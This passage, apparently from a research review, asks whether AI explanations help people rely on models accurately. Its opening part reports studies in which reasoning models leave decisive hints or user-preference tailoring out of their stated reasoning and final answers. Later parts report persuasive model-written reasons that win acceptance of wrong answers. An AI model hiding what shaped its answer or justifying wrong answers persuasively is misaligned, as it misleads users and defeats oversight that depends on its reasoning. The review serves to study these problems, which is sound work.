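These rates vary between studies and with the scoring method. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement could explain the difference. Scoring the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

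For users, the more important result may be that models mentioned the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Someone who reads only the answer would learn much less than the experiments on reasoning suggest.

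Hints in an exam question are artificial, and an assistant is more likely to pick up cues from a user's emails or notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as their politics, then asked a question whose answer those preferences might slant. They counted tailoring as disclosed only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models disclosed tailoring less often when the cue came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

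Asking models for disclosure did not reliably help. When the researchers told models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between undisclosed tailoring to information from tools and undisclosed tailoring to the user's message narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring to the user's message increased.

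*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), however, found that models tended to write out the steps for decoding a complicated hint even when they could have decoded it without doing so. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time.

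### Is an incomplete reason an unfaithful one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count reasoning as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, and any short text must leave most of them out. In cases where the reasoning did not mention a decisive hint, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint.

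They also sampled many responses to the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was nearly 90% for one small model but below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference when the hints were in attached data or visual markers.

The objection makes a fair point about what "unfaithful" means and is a good reason not to dismiss all written reasoning as invention. It gives weaker support to the claim that users can correct a model, because a true but partial account can still omit the input that caused the error, and a user sees one response, not sixteen. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings do not yet solve this problem. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), they gave no improvement over the transcript alone in tests of what would change a model's behaviour.

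### Displays that can be faithful

Some models need no separate explanation because users can read the model itself. Examples are the lender's linear score in the first section and additive models, whose curves users can read and edit. The formulas show exactly how these models compute their outputs, although bars computed from the formulas still depend on a baseline.

Simple models are often less accurate on images and text, but they were not less accurate on the tables of data in Krishna and colleagues' experiments. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum converted into a probability, matched the neural network at 84% accuracy on the criminal defendants and beat it by 74% to 70% on German loan applicants. A lender in that position loses no accuracy by using the model it can read. For images, designers have tried to build the explanation into the network itself. The maps from one such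 network, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), change substantially when its weights are randomised, so they at least pass the test that guided backpropagation failed.

With other models, faithfulness is easier to establish for a narrow question than for a general one such as "which inputs mattered?" A lender who wants to know whether its model uses postcodes can change the postcode on many applications, keep everything else the same, and see whether any score changes. For the model in the table above, no score would change, so the lender could stop worrying about the +20.

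## Whether highlighted inputs make reliance more accurate

A display that correctly shows the driving inputs may still not help the person who reads it. To test whether it helps, most researchers recruit online workers or other members of the public, give them advice from a classifier or a price predictor, and let them make the final decision. They measure how much people say they trust the system, how well they use its advice, or both.

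### Reported trust rises a little

On average, people report slightly more trust in a system that comes with explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust. This correlation is weak by the scale they give in the text, though they call it moderate in the abstract. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one display affects trust. Two thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, not by behaviour.

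*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a similarly small rise in trust. When 128 people saw a language model's explanation alongside charts about another model, their average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, and their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96.

De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, measured both trust and behaviour in 215 people who played a game about mushrooms. Players decided whether to eat or avoid each of 12 mushrooms, with advice from an AI and feedback after every choice. Everyone played twice, once with a model that was 96% accurate in testing and once with a model that was 60% accurate because the researchers had reversed 30% of the labels in its training data. About a third of the players saw only the advice. Another third also saw LIME scores for features such as odour and gill colour. The rest saw counterfactual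 explanations, which describe small changes to the mushroom that would have reversed the advice.

Players who saw the LIME scores reported the most trust. They averaged 4.98 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 4.60 for counterfactuals and 4.50 for advice alone. The scores raised trust in the poor model about as much as in the good one, and the researchers conclude that explanations may lead to over-reliance when nobody can guarantee a system's performance. But their own figures for behaviour point the other way:

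| Share of advice that players followed | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 84% | 84% |
| Advice with counterfactuals | 84% | 81% |
| Advice with LIME scores | 93% | 75% |

Players without explanations followed both models equally often, even though they had feedback after every mushroom. Players with LIME scores followed the good model more and the poor model less, although they said they trusted both more. This is good evidence that the scores helped people tell a good model from a bad one. It is weaker evidence about individual decisions, because the researchers did not separate right advice from wrong advice, and a player who rejects a quarter of a poor model's recommendations may be rejecting the correct ones.

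### People who could read the whole model

An attribution may fail to help because it misdescribes the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by showing people the model itself. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in total and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

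The workers estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the formula used two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

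In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the predictions they were shown.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who saw the formula could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, but they moved less far from the inflated price than people who saw a black box. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. People who saw the formula made larger errors on its price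 than people who saw a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

The later experiments tested whether this result would hold up:

- In the second, 750 people saw prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country. The formula again made them less likely to correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment.
- In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned that there was a model. The formula no longer did any detectable harm.
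- In the fourth, 800 people took part, and half of them saw a message in red that pointed out the odd combination of rooms. The formula did harm without the message and made no detectable difference with it.

The researchers suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The harm therefore seems to depend on the procedure, and a designer can remove it. But none of the experiments found that people caught more of a model's large errors when they could see how it worked, which is the benefit advocates of transparent models expect.

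The formula did help the researchers find the model's weakness. They chose the odd apartments by reading the coefficients and working out where the model would go wrong, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Unlike the workers, whose task was to price an apartment, the researchers had time to study the model and were looking for faults.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

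Most classifiers can report a confidence score, which estimates the probability that an answer is right. The score doesn't show which inputs drove the answer, but it is directly relevant to whether to accept the advice, and displaying it takes almost no effort. An explanation ought to help people judge the advice better than they could with the score alone.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared the two. Participants read short profiles from the 1994 US census and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's information and chose between their own answer and the AI's. The AI was right in 75% of cases, and people alone were right in about 65%.

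In the main experiment, with 72 people, those who saw confidence scores switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, people switched about equally often at every level of confidence. In a second experiment, people saw bars showing the Shapley value of each attribute, such as age and occupation. They switched at much the same rate whatever the AI's confidence, as did people who saw only its answer. The researchers had hoped that people would recognize an uncertain prediction because no bar stood out.

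The experiment compared nine people who saw the bars with nine who saw confidence scores and nine who saw neither. Groups this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, so the experiment is better evidence for confidence scores than against explanations. Even the confidence scores did not make final decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too, and people did worse than the AI at every level of confidence, so someone who rightly doubted the AI had no better answer to replace it with.

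In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test. They began by noting that in each of eight earlier studies of explanations, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was advising. Four of the eight appear below, including the studies of incomes and apartment prices.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
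| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Judging incomes | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Pricing apartments (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When the AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more advice will make them more accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that this happened with the fake reviews. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy rose because the AI was usually right and people without help were close to guessing.

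Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. In the review tasks, people earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

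One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a LIME highlight of the words that most influenced the answer. Some people saw highlights for both possible answers, and some saw phrases that a researcher picked by hand. For the logic questions, where highlighting would have helped little, people read short arguments that a researcher prepared from a textbook.

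Every group with an AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone, which the earlier studies had not achieved. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%, and people who also saw the highlighted words 88%. No kind of explanation did significantly better than the confidence score in any of the three tasks. The hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's, so poor highlighting is unlikely to be the whole reason for the lack of significant improvement.

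On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in the average. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy when it is right offsets a five-point loss when it is wrong. This trade-off did not appear on book reviews, where people who saw highlights did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its errors were easy to spot.

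Participants' opinions made the explanations look more helpful than their accuracy did. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-picked phrases, with a counter-argument whenever the AI was unsure, said the AI's help had been useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

### What the pooled results compare

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's advice with highlighted words did six points better than people with no AI, but people who saw the advice without highlighted words did at least as well. An experiment that compared only the first two groups could easily lead researchers to attribute the benefit of the advice to the explanations.

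*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) makes the same point about its own results on two datasets. Seeing an AI's predictions generally improved people's decisions, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. The researchers write that without a group that saw only the predictions, it would have been reasonable but wrong to conclude that explainable AI had improved the decisions.

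A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found that people who had an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no AI, but not detectably better than people who had the advice alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, adds that the meta-analysis covered 44 studies from only nine papers and found explanations more effective for text than for tables of data. With so few papers, that difference may come from the tasks researchers chose.

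The largest synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), had a different aim. It compares how well a person and an AI do together with how well the person does alone, and with how well the better of the two does alone. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

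Neither comparison tests explanations directly. But Vaccaro and colleagues also split the results according to whether people had seen an explanation of any kind, and explanations made no significant difference to either comparison:

| Performance of person and AI together | Without an explanation (228 results) | With an explanation (142 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.65 | +0.62 |
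| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.21 | −0.25 |

This split is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, a real benefit might not show up in the averages. But the averages agree with what Bansal and colleagues found when they assigned people at random. The comparison with people working alone may also overstate the benefit of AI advice in general, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which the AI helps.

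Confidence scores do little better. Human-model combinations performed worse than the better partner alone, by 0.12 with confidence scores and by 0.29 without them, and the difference between those figures could be due to chance. The calibration that Zhang and colleagues observed has not led to a clear gain across the wider literature.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more than explanations did. When people were better, the two together outperformed either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People correctly identified 81% of bird photographs alone and 90% with the AI's help. They correctly judged 55% of hotel reviews alone and 69% with help, which was still below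 the AI's 73%. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

In experiments from 2020, people and AI together did much worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.56), but they did about as well in experiments from 2022 (0.01) and 2023 (0.11). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that researchers have become better at designing experiments in which people and AI can complement each other, and nothing in their figures indicates that explanations caused the improvement.

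### Experiments in which explanations helped

The most encouraging results come from three mushroom-picking experiments by psychologists and computer scientists at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, described in JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*. Participants used an imaginary phone app that examined a photograph of a mushroom, listed the most likely species with a percentage for each, and showed which were edible. Participants then said whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it.

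Some participants also saw a GradCAM heatmap and, for each likely species, the photograph that the network treated as most similar to the one in question. Because everyone saw the predictions and percentages, the comparison isolates what these explanations added.

In an online experiment with 410 people, those who saw the explanations made significantly more correct decisions. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The researchers repeated the test at an arts festival in Linz, where visitors walked through an artificial forest and scanned model mushrooms with a tablet. Explanations again improved decisions in the data from 328 visitors, but some of the first experiment's findings about reported trust did not recur.

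Many festival visitors said they found the heatmap hard to understand and mostly looked at the similar photographs. The third experiment, with 501 people online, therefore tested each display separately, along with a new display that labelled what the network had responded to. The similar photographs helped most.

A user can compare a photograph of a similar mushroom with the one they picked. If the app identifies a death cap as an edible parasol, but the most similar parasol it can find looks quite different, the user has a reason not to eat the mushroom. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the identification, but this only helps a user who knows which parts of a mushroom distinguish the species. The Linz experiments are good evidence that explanations can improve on advice alone, but much weaker evidence for highlighting inputs in particular.

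The benefit also depended on whether the explanation matched the advice. The researchers classed explanations as reassuring or worrying, with a heatmap that highlights the background being an example of a worrying one. The photographs and the labelled display worked particularly well when right advice came with a reassuring explanation and wrong advice with a worrying one. The researchers had chosen the mushrooms by hand, making sure to include both kinds of explanation. Outside an experiment, the benefit would depend on how often wrong advice comes with a worrying explanation.

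Highlighted words also helped in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, where they made people more likely to replace a wrong answer with correct advice. This gain and the smaller one in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* may have occurred because people became more willing to accept advice, which helps when the AI is usually right.

### Whether warnings or practice help

People might use a heatmap better if they knew the model's limits or had more practice. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested both ideas in a preregistered experiment with 418 people selected to reflect the UK population by age, sex and region. Each person rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the assessment was likely to be, and a heatmap made with integrated gradients. Because everyone saw the heatmaps,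 the study cannot show whether they helped.

The five groups received different introductions to the AI. The first saw no examples of its assessments, the second saw confident examples, the third saw unconfident examples, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness could greatly alter the AI's answer even though the lesion was the same. The researchers then measured how far each person's trust was from the AI's performance on the cases that person had seen.

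The examples alone had little effect. Compared with seeing no examples, the warning about small changes affected people's ratings of single cases on some measures, but it made no reliable difference to their scores on a general trust questionnaire. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses.

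The set of cases that a person happened to receive explained about 31% of the variance in how well their trust in single cases matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that experience with a system matters more than information about it. But part of the effect of the case set may arise even if people notice nothing about the AI's performance. Someone who always gives the AI 70% trust will look well calibrated on a set where it is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it is right half the time. Consistent with this, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variance in the trust ratings themselves.

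A recent *Nature Medicine* study led by Orson Xu also used images of skin conditions, but the AI explained its assessments in plain language. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), these explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right. They also made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong.

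## Whether a language model's reasons and sources make reliance more accurate

Language models justify their answers in ordinary sentences, and many chatbots also link to sources. Unlike a heatmap or a chart of Shapley values, a sentence takes no training to read. The reasons a model gives often leave out the factors that determined its answer, but a reader might still use them to judge whether the answer is right.

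### Puzzles and law questions

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with students. In the law-test experiment, a model's reasons raised both the agreement rate and the recovery rate. The other two experiments used visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from eight options.

In the first puzzle experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing each one. The explanation was a written reason from Claude 3.7 for half the puzzles and a heatmap for the other half.

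| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose when people saw the AI's answer but did not rise further when they saw the explanation, which was the only step that raised their confidence. Explanations had little chance to help, because people had already answered twice before they saw one. The averages also combine results for written reasons and heatmaps.

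The second puzzle experiment avoided both problems. It split 100 people into five groups of 20. One group had no AI, and the other four each saw a different display. Everyone solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. People without the AI got 24.6% right, and people who saw only its answers got 53.5%. Adding a heatmap raised this to 55.0%, adding a written reason raised it to 57.0%, and adding the AI's probability for each of the eight options raised it to 60.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

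People who read reasons recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. Each group had 20 people who each saw four AI errors, so these rates represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = .055). It may also not be due to the display, because the reasons came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a separate image network called DCNet. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each group to make its AI right on exactly six, so some groups may have faced errors that were easier to spot.

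Cohen and colleagues also calculated the score for a rule that accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top option led by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise used the person's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, more than any group achieved.

In the law-test experiment, 80 people answered ten four-option questions, again with an AI that was right on six of them. The experts' reasons came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues.

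| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's reasons did better than every other group and better than the AI alone. The gain in accuracy is large and statistically clear. The gain in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

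Written reasons helped much more with law questions than with puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate sentences back into shapes. They acknowledge that the two tasks also used different models. In addition, the researchers asked the model to justify only its chosen answer for the puzzles, but to write a sentence or two about every option for the law questions. A reader whose AI had picked the wrong option on a law question could therefore still read about the right one and compare the two. This difference could explain the result equally well, and the experiment cannot separate the explanations.

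In the first version of their paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, the researchers argued that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. They dropped both the title and the claim in revision. The law-test result is hard to reconcile with that claim. In both group comparisons, people also gave the highest trust and clarity ratings to the display that made them most accurate, although the first version described such ratings as poor predictors of performance.

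### More persuasive reasons

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that people did not rely on a model's forecasts more accurately when it gave reasons for them. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and judged either whether that person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive reason for it. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

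None of the reasons detectably changed accuracy. People followed significantly more predictions with neutral reasons than with none, and the increase for mildly persuasive reasons was just short of significance. Extremely persuasive reasons had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. These reasons also made people slower to decide.

Another analysis, not planned in advance, suggests why the extra reliance did not help. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding reasons increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones. About 30% of people who saw predictions alone or with a neutral reason did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive reasons, although that difference could be due to chance.

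Reasons helped in the experiment with logic questions but not in the one about whether students passed. This may be because readers can check the argument for an answer to a logic question, while a student's study hours and family background aren't enough to determine the result.

### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

Even when readers can check an argument, its layout may affect whether they find a mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for the step with the error or said there was none.

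| Format | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted error found | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| General template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |

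A false alarm here means that someone saw an error in reasoning that had none. This could lead a user to reject correct advice. The series of smaller questions had the highest rate of false alarms, although more people chose it as the best format for locating errors than any other format.

The false-alarm rates are based on very few judgements. Each person saw each format once in this part of the study, and some of the solutions contained errors, which leaves roughly 25 correct solutions per format. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is therefore about two false alarms versus five. The differences in finding planted errors are larger and harder to attribute to chance. People found almost all the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, but little more than half of those in their favourite format, a plan followed by a solution.

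These figures probably overstate how well people would do with a real chatbot. Lim and colleagues told people to look for errors, and each faulty solution contained one clear mistake, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the problem. The study also measured whether people could find errors, not whether they made better decisions about the answer.

### Reasons compared with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasons with links to sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no style questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An imaginary model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of reasons, three links, both or neither.

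The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy, model right 50% of the time | Accuracy, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

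Reasons made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding reasons to sources raised the agreement rate on right answers by 6.5 points but lowered the recovery rate on wrong ones by 8.7 points. On these figures, adding reasons makes people more accurate only if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. Many chatbots would exceed that on everyday questions, though people might also behave differently if the questions were easier.

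People's ratings followed a similar pattern. When an answer came with reasons alone, people rated how well it was justified at 5.52 out of 7 if it was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. With sources alone, the ratings were 4.45 and 3.90. The researchers had produced the reasons by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and people evidently found both explanations equally convincing.

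Three of the twelve defences of wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the reasons were contradictory, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent. Only three questions had contradictory reasons, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

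Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not click and 19.5% for people who had no links. Clicking was voluntary, so the people who did it may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually got the wrong answer when the model was wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

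Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its answers. Nine thought the answers included an at least partly faithful account of how the system had reached them. Some inferred this from the step-by-step layout, and others from the sources. One participant thought a citation meant the information had come from that source, although a model can add a citation to an answer it has already produced. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers.

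### Evidence beside the answer

Opening a link takes effort, so people may use evidence more if it is already in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people. Participants checked eight claims with an AI that labelled each one true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong about half of them. Two passages of evidence were one click away in the same window. Some people also read the AI's reasons for its verdict, and others read its reasons for being certain or uncertain. Both kinds of reasons quoted the passages.

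In a pilot with five people, participants often read the passages and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added a time limit and asked people to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, instead of judging whether the claim was true.

| Shown with the verdict and passages | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 73% | 36% | 83% |
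| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the level of certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

People used about twice as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, whether or not they read reasons. The small differences in how the groups used verdicts could be due to chance. Reasons made people less likely to open all the passages, perhaps because they treated a quotation as a substitute for reading them. But only three of the 208 people never opened a passage, a very different result from the one for links in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

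Warren and colleagues conclude that reasons need not cause over-reliance when people can easily see the evidence. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment could open the passages, so it did not measure how much the passages themselves helped. Participants could also easily avoid a wrong verdict without knowing the right one by choosing "Do more research", an option that users who must settle on an answer don't have.

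People who trusted the AI more said they had used its reasons more often and the evidence less often. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations were small and cannot show whether distrust caused the checking or resulted from it. They do suggest that the people most likely to accept a wrong answer are also less likely to look at the evidence against it.

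Reasons can also cite evidence from the question itself. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and short explanations, and then gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI would have been right 59.4% of the time. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever at least one of the two was correct would have scored 77.6%.

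Most of this improvement seems to have had little to do with explanations. The researchers coded the reasons teams gave on video for revising their answers. Teams followed agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of these decisions, relied on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and cited an explanation in only 4.4%. Agreement could also mislead them. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt available correct advice 64.5% of the time.

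Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question seemed useful, as they were associated with a 12% increase in how often teams abandoned wrong answers. In one round, one AI agreed with the players and reported 95% confidence, while a second disagreed with 80% confidence but pointed to the wording of the question. The players trusted the second AI's citation more and correctly switched answers.

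Gor and colleagues also tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that the AI was right, and which predicted that people would choose its answer. Understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by a language model, predicted that an answer was right. Players' choices were better predicted by quotation marks and wording that resembled the question. A reference to specific evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both outcomes. Because the researchers did not assign explanations at random, AIs that cited clues may have been better in other ways, or may have cited clues more often on easier questions.

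### What a cited passage adds to a stated reason

A reader can check a model's stated reason against their own knowledge and look for contradictions in it. If the reason is coherent and the reader does not know the subject, they have few other ways to judge it. When the model cites a source, the reader can also check the answer against the cited passage, which someone else wrote and which stays the same whatever answer the model defends. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people wrote that they had gone against the model's answer when its sources contradicted that answer.

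A page that the model found only after answering can show that the answer is wrong, but not which input or training material led to the error, so it is more useful for checking the answer than for correcting the model.

Checking also depends on the quality of the passage and on someone reading it. Kim and colleagues point out that chatbots sometimes invent sources or cite pages that do not support what they say. Several of their participants found answers more credible merely because they included links, so a bad source that nobody opens could do more harm than no source. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could mislead people with genuine quotations taken out of context. In their study, which removed the names of the sources, some participants judged a passage's credibility by whether it contained statistics.

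Some questions have no outside passage to cite. The answer to a logic question depends on an argument, and the best available evidence is the question's wording, which the reader already has. For these questions, a written reason can point the reader to the relevant words and explain the steps that connect them, as ChatGPT-5's reasons may have done for the law questions.

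## Why explanations lead to over-trust, and what reduces it

In several of the experiments so far, explanations made people accept more of a system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers have proposed at least five causes, which call for different remedies, though more than one may operate at once. For example, a clearer display won't help much if people barely read explanations, and making people read more slowly won't help much if they already read them but can't tell a good one from a bad one.

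### An explanation as a sign of competence

People may take an explanation as evidence that a system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews several experiments in which the mere presence of explanations raised trust, including one in which their quality made no difference.

This cause applies only if people don't read explanations closely, and many don't. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out, the same task as in the team's experiment on trust questionnaires. Everyone answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the influential inputs as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the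 wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

The longer explanations still persuaded people. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, a bar chart raised the odds of switching about fivefold, and a paragraph of text raised them more than sixfold. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

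The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. They spent about twice as long on suggestions that contradicted their first answer. The text and bar charts also came from a later round with a different model, which may explain some of their effect.

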